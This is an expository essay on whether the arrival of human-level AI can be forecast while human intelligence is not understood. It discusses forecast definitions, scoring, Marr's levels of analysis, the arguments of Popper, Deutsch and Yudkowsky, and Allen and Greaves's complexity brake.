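# Can the arrival of human-level AI be predicted while human intelligence is not understood?

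## What is being predicted, and what is not understood

Human-level AI is a machine that can do the full range of intellectual work that people do, from drafting a contract to designing an experiment or learning an unfamiliar trade from a manual. People have predicted when it will arrive since computers were new, and they still disagree. Some say it is ten years away, and others say a century. Still others ask how anyone could know, when nobody can explain in any detail how a human mind does this work.

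The gap between the ten years and the century is realistic. The background note to *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, a question opened in 2020 on the forecasting website Metaculus, cites a survey in which half of the AI researchers gave even odds of "high level machine intelligence" by 2040, while a fifth expected even odds only in 2100 or later. Each of these answers is a timeline forecast, meaning a statement of when human-level AI will arrive, given as a date or as probabilities spread over dates. If the third person's objection is sound, it applies to all such forecasts. How strong the objection is depends on which event the forecasters are dating and what exactly about human intelligence nobody understands.

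### The event behind the date

Forecasters seldom use the phrase "human-level AI" as it stands, because no judge can watch a machine attempt the full range of intellectual work. To make a forecast that can be checked, they have to choose a stand-in, and the predicted date depends on that choice.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a Forecasting Research Institute survey of AI specialists and people with strong forecasting records, uses a demanding stand-in for human-level AI, under the more common name artificial general intelligence (AGI). A commercially available system must be able to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. Running it must also cost no more than five times the equivalent human labour. A machine that was better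 than nine in ten lawyers and nine in ten accountants would still fail if it fell short in one other desk job. A machine that could do every job would fail if it cost ten times the human wage. The cost condition has little to do with intelligence, but it has a good deal to do with whether anyone would notice the machine's effect on the economy.

The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panellists how likely it was that, before 2100, more than half of them would agree that such a system existed, and in what year. Strictly, they were predicting when their collective opinion would change, which could be some years after the system arrived or before it. A footnote to the same write-up instead describes a system that beats top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, which is a higher standard than the 90th-percentile human.

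The 2020 question on Metaculus, which now asks about "weakly general AI", sets a much lower one. A single unified system has to do four things, all of which a typical college-educated person can manage:

- pass a Turing test (a conversation in which judges try to tell machine from human) of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize;
- score at least 90% on a set of sentences whose pronouns only common sense can resolve;
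- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, working from images of the pages;
- learn the old Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* well enough to explore all 24 rooms, on less than 100 hours of play.

"Unified" means that the system can, for instance, explain its reasoning on an exam question, so four specialist programs joined together would not qualify. If people dispute whether a system qualifies, the question's author and two AI experts vote.

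A machine could meet all four conditions and be useless as an accountant. Another might do most of the world's desk work and fail only because of its training data. The exam condition allows fewer than ten SAT papers in that data, and a system trained on a large part of the internet has very probably seen more.

At one reading in 2026, the median Metaculus forecast was September 2027 for weakly general AI and November 2030 for a stricter "general AI" question, while the Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a median of 2050. Some of that gap is real disagreement about the pace of progress, and some comes from defining the event differently. Two people who predict "ten years" and "a century" may agree once they settle on which event they are predicting.

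### What would make a forecast meaningful

A probability distribution shows how uncertain a forecaster is, which a single date such as "2040" does not. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert put the chance of AGI before 2100 at 80% and, if it does come by then, gave a 25% chance of its coming by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying these gives overall chances of roughly 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, with a 20% chance of no agreed AGI this century. The results are approximate because the figures are medians of separate answers. A headline that read "experts expect AGI by 2050" would therefore present as likely an outcome with only about a 40% chance.

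Meteorologists faced this problem long before AI forecasters did. Allan Murphy, who studied how to judge weather forecasts, held that leaving out the uncertainty "generally results in the largest possible reduction in quality and value". Brown quotes this line at the start of *Verification of Precipitation Forecasts*, a survey of methods for checking rain forecasts.

Giving a distribution does not answer the third person, though, who can ask "How could you know?" about "20% by 2039" as easily as about "2039", and can ask why the figure is 20% rather than 2% or 60%. People who call a timeline forecast meaningless may be making any of three complaints, and a reply to one often doesn't address the others.

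People who say that the arrival of human-level AI cannot be predicted may mean that nobody could ever score the prediction. A prediction that gives a date and a test, such as "A system will meet the four Metaculus conditions by the end of 2040", can turn out true or false. "Machines will one day think" gives neither, so nothing could count against it. Probabilities are harder to score, because a single outcome seldom refutes them. Metaculus now titles its four-condition question *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), and in 2025 its forecasters gave a 25% chance that a system would qualify by early January 2026. If none had qualified by then, the forecasters would not have been wrong, since they had called failure three times as likely as success. A common scoring rule squares the gap between the probability and the result, counting success as 1 and failure as 0,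 so lower scores are better. If no system qualified, a forecast of 25% would score about 0.06, an even bet 0.25, and certainty of success 1, the worst possible score. A forecast can be scored this way even if the forecaster had no good reason for it.

The second complaint is about whether a forecast has a reason behind it. A forecast is justified if the evidence at the time supports it over its rivals. Someone who forecasts rain for a given day in 2040 because of a coin toss has made a forecast that can be scored, but has no evidence for it. If it does rain, they were lucky. Conversely, an event given a well-grounded 90% probability will fail to happen about one time in ten.

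A forecast's usefulness depends on the decision, so if the complaint is that the forecast can't help anyone decide anything, it holds only for some decisions. A medical school planning courses for doctors who will practise until 2070 may need to know only whether the chance of human-level AI within their careers is negligible. A very wide probability distribution over arrival dates is enough for that, but it would be useless to an investor choosing between investing this year and next.

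Murphy (1993), in *What is a good forecast?*, divided the goodness of forecasts in a similar way. He called the match between forecast and outcome "quality", and the benefit to people who make decisions with the forecast "value". The remaining kind, "consistency", is the match between what forecasters say and what they privately judge, which Brooks and Doswell (1996) call their "best judgments about the weather". A forecaster can honestly report a baseless hunch and still be consistent. Murphy's scheme leaves out justification, perhaps because weather forecasters could largely do without it. They issue a forecast every day, and after a few years they can tell from the record whether their method works, whatever the theory behind it. Human-level AI will arrive at most once, so its forecasters cannot build up such a record. "Wait and see" does not answer the third person's question, which is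 about justification.

### What "the mechanism is unknown" means

The complaint that human intelligence is not understood is ambiguous, because there is more than one thing to understand about a brain. In *Vision*, a book on how the brain turns images into knowledge of the world, David Marr (1982) argued that no one could understand perception by thinking only about nerve cells and their connections, just as no one could understand flight by studying only feathers. An anatomist could describe every part of a feather but would need aerodynamics to explain its shape.

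Marr illustrated the idea with a supermarket cash register, which he thought one had to understand at three levels. The first, computation, is what the device does and why that is the right thing to do. The register adds rather than multiplies because of rules that every shopper takes for granted: buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the goods does not change the bill, nor does splitting them into two piles, and returning an item cancels its price. Marr argued that these rules pick out addition without any knowledge of how the machine works. The second level, the procedure or algorithm, is how the device represents numbers and the steps by which it combines them, such as adding decimal digits from the right and carrying. The third is the physical level of wires and transistors. The levels constrain one another only loosely. A child adding on paper may follow the same procedure as the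 register with entirely different hardware, and someone could trace every transistor without realising that the register was adding up prices.

For some functions of the brain, scientists can fill in all three. Bechtel and Shagrir (2015), in *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr's Three Levels of Analysis*, describe the circuit that keeps the eyes on target. Signals for how fast the eye should move come in, and a signal for where the eye should be goes out. The computation is integration in the sense of the calculus, that is, adding up velocity over time:

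position now = starting position + the sum of (velocity × time) over each brief moment since

A command of 200 degrees per second that lasts a twentieth of a second moves the eye 10 degrees, and the circuit has to supply the signal that holds it there. It must integrate the velocity command to get that signal, because the eye's change in position is the integral of its velocity. A circuit that computed anything else would leave the eye pointing the wrong way. In the usual account, the circuit keeps a running total. A network of cells sustains its own activity, and each incoming burst raises or lowers the level. Researchers still disagree about how the cells hold the total so steadily, but in cats, monkeys and goldfish the network for horizontal movements appears to sit in two small clusters of cells in the brainstem.

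Every definition of human-level AI has to include the ability to find a workable approach to an unfamiliar kind of problem. At the physical level, neuroscientists know a great deal about neurons, synapses (the junctions through which neurons signal to one another), and which brain regions are active when people reason. At the level of procedure, there are rival theories. At the level of computation, nobody can write down what is being computed in the way that one can write "addition" or "integration". Engadget's opinion piece *We don't understand AI because we don't understand intelligence* emphasizes this gap and quotes two psychologists who report that some of their colleagues define intelligence as whatever intelligence tests measure. The piece conflates intelligence with consciousness, but it is fair about the lack of an agreed definition.

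The eye-movement case also suggests why the harder case, finding one's way into a new problem, is still hard to explain. Theorists recognised the integrator quickly because physicists had already described the relation between velocity and position, and they had only to notice that the circuit mirrored it. Bechtel and Shagrir remark that Marr was too optimistic in supposing that theorists would always find such a clue in the outside world. No one has yet found a textbook relation that the brain might be mirroring in the harder case.

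Forecasters can define the event they are predicting without understanding human intelligence. An employer can tell that a machine does an accountant's work without a theory of how accountants think, and the Forecasting Research Institute's definition relies on this kind of judgment. The dispute is over whether not knowing how people do such work makes forecasts of what machines will be able to do less reliable.

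### Knowing the parts and knowing why they work

Marr's levels separate two kinds of knowledge. This report calls the first component understanding, which means knowing how each part of a system responds to its inputs without knowing how the whole produces its abilities. It calls the second functional understanding, which means knowing why the parts, arranged as they are, produce those abilities.

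Bechtel and Shagrir illustrate the difference with a very small circuit from cell biology, common in the control of genes, in which X and Y suppress each other. Someone with component understanding knows how far each falls as the other rises, while someone with functional understanding sees that the arrangement is a switch. Over a wide range of conditions, the switch needs a strong signal to turn on and then stays on until the signal has dropped much lower, which lets a cell force reversible steps to happen in order. A person who had only the response curves could still simulate the circuit on a computer and watch it flip, but could not explain why it flipped except by pointing to the simulation.

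In *Whole Brain Emulation*, a study of what it would take to copy a brain into software, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) apply the same distinction to the whole brain. They think it entirely possible that scientists could know every component of the brain and how they all interact, yet still have no insight into how these give rise to intelligence. Working out function from parts takes an afternoon for two genes, but there is no guarantee that anyone will ever do it for the brain's roughly 86 billion neurons. Everyone in the dispute agrees that a functional understanding of the mind is currently missing.

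### Four positions

They disagree about what follows. One camp holds that without functional understanding no date is justified, the century as little as the decade.

A second camp argues that human-level AI is far off because it requires an understanding of human intelligence that we are nowhere near having. Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen wrote in 2011, as quoted by Engadget, that the necessary software "requires a prior scientific understanding of the foundations of human cognition". But "far off" is also a forecast, so anyone who rejects all forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive must reject this one too.

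Whole brain emulation means software that reproduces a particular brain's internal causal workings from a detailed scan. Its advocates answer that engineers could copy human intelligence part by part "without necessarily understanding it" (Sandberg, 2013, *Feasibility of whole brain emulation*).

The remaining camp holds that developers can build AI by training it, and forecasters can follow its progress from outside, without a theory of the mind. For example, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a 50% chance that by 2030 an AI model would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom wrote that AI, unlike brain emulation, had no clear metric of how far away success was, but people in this camp think it now has some.

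## The case that no date is justified without a theory of the mind

People who reject all timeline forecasts usually begin with something that is missing. In 2006 the roboticist Alan Winfield pictured it as a design: someone who wants to build a cathedral has all the materials but no plan. The builder can count the stones and price the labour, and still cannot say when the cathedral will be finished. Put in steps, the argument goes like this:

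1. Nobody can build human-level AI without first making a discovery about how intelligence works.
2. Nobody knows what that discovery consists of.
3. Nobody can measure the distance to a discovery without knowing what it consists of.
4. A confident date, near or far, requires some measure of the distance that remains.
5. So no confident date, near or far, has a basis.

People can sometimes forecast things that have never been done. Scaruffi (2018), in *The Timeframe of Artificial General Intelligence*, compares AI with a crewed flight to Pluto. Nobody has made such a flight, but rockets exist, so a rocket scientist can work out what it would take. Scaruffi thinks nobody can do the same for a machine with general intelligence, because the technology it would use does not exist yet.

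### Why nobody can foresee a discovery

The philosopher Karl Popper tried to prove something close to this in the 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*. He was arguing against the belief, which he ascribed to Marxists among others, that history follows laws from which we can predict its course. *Can we predict the future course of history?*, an essay on the book, outlines the proof. The growth of knowledge strongly influences human history, and no rational or scientific method can predict how scientific knowledge will grow, so nobody can predict the course of history. The proof depends on the claim about scientific knowledge, which Popper defended on the grounds that we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow. A person who could state next year's theory now, along with the grounds for accepting it, would already have discovered it.

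Alasdair MacIntyre, a moral philosopher, took up the point in *After Virtue* (1981) with an example he credits to Popper. In the Old Stone Age, one person predicts to another that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. The other asks what a wheel is. The first describes a rim, spokes and a hub, then realises that nobody is going to invent the wheel because he has just invented it by describing it.

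One obvious objection is that Jules Verne wrote about flying machines before anyone had built one, and the myth of Icarus is far older. MacIntyre has two replies. The first is that anyone who knows what a bird is and what a machine is can combine the two ideas, so a flying machine was new but not radically new. The second is that Verne merely foretold flight, whereas MacIntyre is asking what people can predict on rational grounds. His argument therefore covers only ideas that nobody could put together from existing ones, such as quantum mechanics.

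MacIntyre adds a weaker argument from logic, which the wheel example doesn't depend on. The logician Alonzo Church proved in the 1930s that no mechanical procedure can sort every formula of arithmetic into the provable and the unprovable. MacIntyre infers that no computer program could pick out even some of the unproven statements that mathematicians will prove in the next ten years. But Church ruled out only a procedure that is right about every formula, and a program could still be right about many. Besides, any proof that people write down in ten years will have a limited length, and a computer could in principle check every possible proof up to that length, though it might need longer than the age of the universe.

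### Deutsch's missing idea

The physicist David Deutsch, who admires Popper, applied this reasoning to AI. In *Creative Blocks*, Deutsch (2012) argues that human-level AI must be possible because brains obey the laws of physics, and a general-purpose computer with enough time and memory can imitate anything that does. He says he proved the second point in the 1980s. In his view, researchers still lack an idea, because what sets human brains apart is the ability to create new explanations, and nobody can specify that ability the way programmers specify everything else a program does.

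The cash register from Marr's *Vision* shows what he means. Its programmer can say beforehand what the correct total is for any basket of shopping, but nobody can say beforehand what the correct explanation of an unsolved problem is, because that would require having already solved it. A programmer who wants a machine to do the inventing faces the same difficulty that the Stone Age speaker had with the wheel.

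Deutsch concluded that the field had made no progress in its six decades. A reader in *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet*, an online discussion of his essay, objected that probabilistic graphical models, which are programs that reason about uncertain causes and effects, had been a very important advance. It is hard to see how either could prove the other wrong, because they would first have to agree on what counts as a step towards human-level AI, and that would require knowing roughly how such an AI would work.

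He thought it was a mistake to call human-level AI either impossible or imminent. He allowed that a single idea might be all that was missing, though it would have to be one of the best anyone had ever had, and he did not conclude that it was far off. No one can tell from that description whether the idea will come within a year or take centuries.

### Late dates need the same missing knowledge

People mostly use this argument against those who say that human-level AI is near. But Popper's reasoning applies equally to those who say it is at least a century away, because they are predicting that nobody will find the missing idea before then.

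The economist David Friedman made this case in 2018 in Cato Unbound, an online journal of the Cato Institute, in reply to the law professor Ryan Calo. Calo had written that AI was "somewhere between a century and infinity away" from approximating all of human cognition, citing an overwhelming scientific consensus. Friedman answered that human-level AI needs both a computer about as powerful as a brain and a program to run on it. He expected a powerful enough computer within a few decades if computers kept improving at their current rate. But nobody knows whether anyone can write the program, or how, so the program could arrive next week, next century or never. He recalled that most experts had thought a program that could beat a human champion at the board game Go was at least five to ten years away, until AlphaGo did it. A confident prediction a century ahead, he wrote, is worth very nearly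 nothing on any major subject except the orbits of asteroids. Astronomers can predict those orbits because they know the laws that govern them.

Friedman does not quite keep to his own rule. He begins by agreeing with Calo that human-level AI is unlikely in the next decade or two, which is a forecast. He may have been thinking of hardware, but if adequate computers are decades away, no computer could run a program written next week.

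Scaruffi departs from it much further. He says that predictions of human-level AI concern a technology that doesn't exist, yet he estimates that it will arrive in roughly 200,000 years, the time he thinks evolution needs to produce a new species at least as intelligent as ours. For a machine that engineers build step by step from present ones, and that could hold a conversation like the one in his book, his answer is "Never". He says he is projecting the very slow progress he has witnessed, but to do that he would have to know how much of the distance to human-level AI that progress has covered. *AGI isn't close*, an essay entered for a prize on the future of AI, likewise starts from Popper and Deutsch and concludes what its title claims, though either philosopher's argument could at most show that nobody knows whether AGI is close.

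The first AI researchers drew the opposite conclusion from the same lack of understanding. Open Philanthropy (2016), in a review of early AI forecasts, quotes a history of the field that says they began to worry about how they could get a machine to think like a human without knowing how humans think. Most of them expected to solve this problem within a few years. Some believed that a few great principles lay behind all intelligent behaviour and that they could find these principles in chess as easily as anywhere else. Their short date depended on a discovery they had not yet made, so it was no better founded than Calo's long one.

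### Flight and the atom

In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2017) gives the fullest argument that late dates are as baseless as early ones. Yudkowsky, who works on AI safety, wrote the essay against people who wanted to wait for a clear sign that advanced AI was close before working on how to make it safe. He argues that to know human-level AI is decades away, one would need to know which advances are missing and how hard each is to achieve, and that people seldom know this until they have achieved them all. He supports this with cases from the history of technology.

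In a speech in Paris in 1908, Wilbur Wright admitted that he had told his brother Orville in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away. They flew two years after that remark. The evidence for it is Wilbur's memory of a private conversation seven years earlier. The brothers had just had a disappointing season with their gliders. That autumn they built a small wind tunnel and measured how much lift different wing shapes gave. Much of what they had been missing turned out to be these measurements, which took a few months to collect. In the summer of 1901, they had no way of knowing that the gap was so small.

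His other example is Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day, who in 1933 dismissed the hope of power from the atom as "moonshine". Yudkowsky says the remark was about fission, but nobody discovered fission until the end of 1938. Rutherford was talking about bombarding atoms with particles, which used far more energy than it released. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, read a newspaper report of the speech and, by his own later account, was annoyed enough to look for a way to prove Rutherford wrong. Soon afterwards he thought of the chain reaction. If an atom absorbed one neutron and released two, each of those could set off another atom, and the process would keep itself going.

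Szilard did not know which element would behave like that. He had a design but no material, the reverse of Winfield's cathedral builder. He applied for a patent in 1934, other physicists split uranium more than four years later, and the first reactor ran in December 1942. In the autumn of 1933, two well-informed physicists held opposite views of whether atomic power was worth pursuing, and an outsider would have had good reason to trust the more eminent one. Yudkowsky draws the general lesson that an invention arrives when the people who know most can make it, so an average expert's failure to see a way forward is weak evidence of when it will arrive.

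These cases show that good scientists can think an invention is remote or hopeless shortly before it arrives, or shortly before somebody sees how to make it. They don't show how often this happens, because they are famous for having been surprises. A fair count would also include all the inventions that people called fifty years away and that took fifty years or longer. Yudkowsky accepts that such inventions exist. He claims that people say "fifty years" when they don't see how to do something, and that this feels the same whether the invention is two years away or fifty.

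If experts were exactly as likely to say "I don't see how" when an invention is fifty years away as when it is two years away, a listener would learn nothing about the date from the remark. But suppose, for illustration, that 95% of experts say it at fifty years and 60% still say it at two. A listener who thought the two distances equally likely should, after hearing one expert say it, put the probability of fifty years at about 61% (95 ÷ (95 + 60)). That is some evidence, but far too little to support a confident date. Yudkowsky notes that the physicist Enrico Fermi was doubtful in 1939 but no longer doubtful three months before he built the reactor. This suggests that insiders do eventually find out, though perhaps too late to help anyone else.

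### Why milestones do not settle the distance

Yudkowsky argues that AI milestones don't show how close human-level AI is, because each success may mean either that AI has come a long way or that the task was easier than people thought. Some had expected that a machine would need real progress towards general intelligence to become world chess champion. But IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 with methods that were hard to apply to anything else, so people learned mostly about chess. Yudkowsky interpreted AlphaGo differently, because its designers had applied fairly general learning techniques to Go, but he still denied that anyone could use this to estimate how many years remained. We might know how long after the Go championship human-level AI tends to arrive if we had watched a thousand Earths develop AI, but we have seen only part of the process on one.

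In his essay, he mocked experts who would not believe that human-level AI was imminent until a machine seemed "pretty smart in interaction and conversation", because he thought it would already be here by then. A later commenter on the essay wrote that ChatGPT did seem pretty smart in conversation, and asked whether that made it human-level AI or the impression was wrong. The prediction that people could still dispute any sign of human-level AI has held up well, and better than his guess about which sign would come last.

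He also thinks many researchers judge the distance to human-level AI by how hard their work feels with the tools they have. He once asked on Twitter how far back one would have to go for a single graduate student today to match in a week anything the whole research community could then do with neural networks. The most common answer was five years. An informal poll is weak evidence for that number, but people who estimate how long a job will take from the speed of today's tools will indeed overestimate it if the tools keep improving.

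In a more famous passage, Yudkowsky describes a conference panel at which most of the eminent speakers agreed that human-level AI was very far off. He asked them from the audience to name the least impressive feat that they were very confident nobody would achieve in the next two years. After a silence, one speaker tentatively suggested a robot that could put away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking any, and another tentatively suggested a score of 80% or 90% on Winograd schemas, which test the ability to work out what a pronoun refers to. He took the silence to mean that the speakers' confidence about the longer term was not based on any real model of progress.

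It may mean less than that. A sports fan can be sure that nobody will run a three-minute mile in the next ten years and still hesitate if asked for the slowest mile time that nobody will beat in the next two. People asked for the *least* impressive feat have to locate a boundary, which is harder than naming something well beyond it. But the fan has more than a century of records and knows how many seconds separate the best runners from three minutes. The panellists had no similar measure of the distance to human-level AI, so Yudkowsky's suspicion was reasonable even if his question could not confirm it.

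### Predicting what and predicting when

So far the argument has treated not knowing what a new idea will be as the same as not knowing when it will come. Popper and MacIntyre give a reason why nobody can predict the content of a radically new idea, but a timeline forecaster does not have to predict the content. The Stone Age speaker who could not predict the wheel without inventing it could still have said, "Within ten years somebody will find an easier way to move heavy loads." He could have said this without knowing about rims and hubs, and he might have had some evidence, such as how many people were tired of dragging things and how they had recently improved the sledge.

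MacIntyre comes close to conceding this in a different context. He imagines a chess player who knows that he and his identical twin always make the same move in the same endgame. If the player learns that his brother faced this position yesterday, he can predict that he will make "the same move as my brother", but he cannot predict that he will move the knight. So a person may be able to predict an event under one description but not under another. "Someone will build a machine that passes this test" and "someone will build a machine that works in this way" may well describe the same event, and timeline forecasters need to predict it only under the first description.

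Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* mentions that some people at the beginning of the twentieth century predicted television without understanding how to make a television set. MacIntyre would presumably answer that television, like the flying machine, was not radically new. But in that sense human-level AI isn't radically new either, since everyone knows what a machine is and what a person can do. Only the means could be radically new, and nobody has to name the means to give a date.

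MacIntyre grants that scholars can explain how often discoveries occur in particular periods, and he cites a tradition of such work that goes back to Francis Galton in the nineteenth century. These rates can be evidence for a date even when nobody sees the event coming. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay illustrates this with a 20-sided die. If you roll it until a 1 comes up, you should expect to need 20 rolls. However many times you fail, you should still expect to need 20 more, so the failures give no warning that a 1 is near. Yet you can say at the start that there is a 51% chance of a 1 within 14 rolls and a 95% chance within 59, because the chance of failing *n* times in a row is 0.95 to the power of *n*.

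So a forecast can be justified even when nobody can see the event approaching. But the forecast for the die depends on knowing how many sides it has. An even chance of success takes 14 rolls with 20 sides and 139 with 200. Nobody knows the equivalent odds for human-level AI, and the rate of other discoveries may be a poor guide because no one has made a discovery quite like it before. The claim that the distance cannot be measured is therefore right only in that the evidence is poor. Popper's argument rules out predicting the idea itself, but it is still possible, though difficult, to estimate when the idea will come.

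Researchers sometimes know part of what a missing discovery must contain. In 1933 Szilard could not name the element he needed, but he could say exactly what it had to do when it absorbed a neutron, so physicists knew what to look for. A discovery that can be specified this way is easier to plan for, and a forecaster might reasonably give a narrower range of dates for it than for one that cannot. Deutsch claims that nobody can specify the ability to create explanations, which would mean that AI researchers do not yet know what they are looking for.

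### Does it take a discovery?

The argument is most vulnerable on whether human-level AI requires a new discovery at all. Popper's point that we cannot know today what we will discover tomorrow does not show that human-level AI depends on such a discovery. Mises Wire compares him to a professor who tells his class that they won't know the answers to some exam questions, because nobody can know the answer to a question they don't know the answer to. The professor's reason is true, but it does not show that the exam contains any such questions.

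Winfield compares AI to a cathedral, which cannot be built without a design. The comparison assumes that a working design requires an understanding of why it works. Medieval masons had plans and rules of proportion handed down from earlier buildings, but they had no theory of forces that explained why a vault stands. They arrived at their designs partly by building things and seeing what fell down, as part of the choir at Beauvais did in 1284. If AI engineers can do likewise, they lack only a working design, which is much less than a theory of the mind.

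Deutsch argues that a new theory has to come first, because nobody can specify the ability to create explanations and so, he thinks, no ordinary programming technique can produce it. But another commenter on Yudkowsky's essay points out that natural selection, a blind process, produced general intelligence without a theory, while shaping brains for quite different problems. Humans can do biochemistry, although none of their ancestors survived by doing it. A defender of Deutsch can reply that evolution took an immense amount of time and that engineers who search as blindly may take as long. But anyone who makes this argument about speed has given up the claim that nobody can build human-level AI without understanding intelligence. Developers who build AI by training it hope to succeed with a similar but faster search.

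Deutsch's later statements leave the point more open than his essay did. *Knowledge Creation and its Risks*, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's summary of a talk he gave at Cambridge, reports his view that human-level AI is inevitable but very hard, that there is no sign of its being imminent, and that progress in AI is not progress towards it. If progress in AI is no guide to how far away human-level AI is, it is unclear what a sign of imminence would look like, or why its absence should reassure anyone. The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked him about a future "GPT-8" that solved quantum gravity and could explain why it had chosen that problem and how it had solved it. Deutsch said that this would convince him. He therefore accepts that one could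 recognise general intelligence from the outside, in a machine whose makers might have no theory of how it thinks. If such a machine appeared without that theory, the discovery he called for would have proved unnecessary.

Anyone who makes this argument on the grounds that nobody knows what is missing faces a further difficulty, because they do not know that a discovery is what is missing. It could be a new theory of explanation, a dozen modest engineering improvements, or more computing power. MacIntyre's distinction between the new and the radically new matters here because people can often track the pace of modest improvements, but nobody can track progress towards an idea that no one has had. Someone would already have to know a fair amount about what is missing to say which kind it is. A consistent agnostic should therefore say only that a discovery may be needed.

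The date would be hard to predict even without the premise. MacIntyre lists sources of unpredictability other than new ideas, including people's inability to predict their own decisions before making them. An observer who could otherwise predict those decisions would have to allow for the effect of the observer's own future actions, which are also undecided. When human-level AI arrives depends on how much companies spend and what governments permit, and a widely believed forecast could change both.

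### Silence or a wide range

The conclusion applies only to "confident" forecasts, meaning narrow claims such as "by 2032" or "not before 2120". A forecast can still spread its probability over many decades, although many people who find the argument persuasive take it as a case for saying nothing. Yudkowsky supposes that the best forecasters of earlier inventions were probably the ones who said "Could be tomorrow, could be decades", both when the invention was a day away and when it was decades away. He thinks that people can rarely predict timing confidently more than a year or two ahead. Yet he still assigns "a significant chunk of probability" to human-level AI arriving with little outward sign, and he praises wide margins of error when other people use them.

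Avoiding a forecast is also harder than it looks. Suppose someone argues that nobody is entitled to be 90% sure that human-level AI will arrive within 25 years, or 90% sure that it won't. If that person then has to choose a probability, it must lie between 10% and 90%. That is a very loose forecast, but it contradicts both Calo and the early enthusiasts. The person can refuse to choose a probability, but a medical school still has to plan its courses. If it plans them as though nothing will change, it has in effect adopted the late date that the argument was supposed to rule out.

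Experts' forecasts can depend heavily on how the question is asked. Yudkowsky cites a survey that Katja Grace and colleagues published in 2017, in which machine-learning researchers put even odds on machines outdoing people at "every task" within 44 years. A randomly chosen group, asked instead when "all occupations" would be fully automatable, gave 121 years. He thought this was what happens when people are asked to estimate something they cannot. Commenters on his essay pointed out that the second group had first answered a series of questions about particular jobs, and may have pushed the final date back to keep it later than the others. On either explanation, a 77-year gap between the answers to two such similar questions is a reason to distrust any narrow range based on one of them.

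Fermi's doubts about the chain reaction show how a rough estimate can be useful without a theory behind it. Yudkowsky reports that in 1939 Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and counts this among the failures of foresight. The story comes from Szilard's recollections, in which Fermi called a chain reaction a remote possibility and the physicist Isidor Rabi asked him what he meant by remote. Fermi said ten per cent, and Rabi replied that ten per cent is not remote if it means that we may die of it. Fermi had no theory that could have settled the question, and the experiments that would settle it were only beginning.

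## The case that missing understanding puts AI far off

Some people argue that human-level AI is far off because nobody understands the mind. In October 2011 Paul Allen, the Microsoft co-founder, and his colleague Mark Greaves published *The Singularity Isn't Near*, an essay against the futurist Ray Kurzweil. Kurzweil had predicted that the singularity, the point at which machines exceed human abilities by so much that nobody can foresee what follows, would come in about 2045. The essay argued that it would take far longer, because people would first have to understand human cognition and had barely begun to. This was itself a prediction, whereas a follower of Popper would have said only that Kurzweil could not know the date.

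### Three ways to get the software

Kurzweil got his date by extending past trends, above all the exponential growth in computing power, under what he called the law of accelerating returns. *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011), a blog post, reprints long passages from both sides. In it, Allen and Greaves reply that such laws "work until they don't", and that faster computers are only part of what Kurzweil needs, because running today's software faster would not make it smarter.

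Allen and Greaves considered three ways to get smarter software, according to a summary by AI Impacts, a group that researches AI timelines (*Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*). Scientists could come to understand the brain in detail, engineers could duplicate a brain, or AI researchers could build something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought all three unlikely by 2045.

To understand the brain by then, neuroscientists would have to make progress much faster than they ever have. Allen and Greaves saw no sign that progress was speeding up. Past advances had come at irregular intervals, and their examples were long-term potentiation (the lasting strengthening of synapses after heavy use), the discovery that cells in the cortex form columns, and neuroplasticity (the brain's capacity to rewire itself).

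Allen and Greaves also did not think that duplicating a brain would avoid the problem. A scan records the brain's structure, but a working model must also include how each part behaves, and they thought scientists understood little about that. Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, replied that scanning lets people simulate systems they don't understand, though on this point Allen and Greaves had said only that people would need to understand the parts.

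That left building an equivalent from scratch, and AI programs in 2011 were brittle. One of Allen's examples was that they could not reliably infer that a tightrope walker must have excellent balance. In *Why the singularity is hard and won’t be happening on schedule*, a forum thread from that year, a commenter objected that Allen was too focused on replicating human intelligence, and guessed that once AI could make such inferences, human-level AI would probably not be far behind. Current chatbots make this inference easily, so the example no longer shows that AI research is stuck, whether or not the guess turns out to be right.

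AI Impacts points out that the whole argument depends on claims about speed, which Allen and Greaves support only with general descriptions. Neuroscientists might still meet a particular date even if they are moving slowly and have a long way to go. Predicting whether they will requires knowing their pace and the remaining distance in the same units, and nobody has either figure.

The singularity, which Allen and Greaves were arguing about, is also a different event from human-level AI. Kurzweil expected machines to match people by 2029 and the singularity to follow in 2045. Even if he is wrong about 2045, human-level AI could still arrive in 2040.

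### The complexity brake

Allen and Greaves gave a reason to expect slow progress, which they called the complexity brake. They argued that as scientists study a natural system more deeply, they need more specialised knowledge to describe it and must extend their theories in increasingly complicated ways. Their main example was the brain. In a passage quoted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), they write that the closer we look at the brain, the more neural variation we find, so understanding its structure "is getting harder as we learn more".

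Suppose that such a brake makes each new layer of understanding take twice as much research as the one before, and that the amount of research scientists do each year doubles every ten years. A new layer would then arrive about once a decade, because the extra effort would cancel out the extra difficulty. Without the brake, the layers would come faster and faster. So if Allen and Greaves are right, exponential growth in research leads only to steady progress, which is a good reply to Kurzweil's extrapolation.

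But this argument can't be used to set a date, because Allen and Greaves did not know how many layers remained. At ten years per layer, three layers would take thirty years and thirty would take three hundred.

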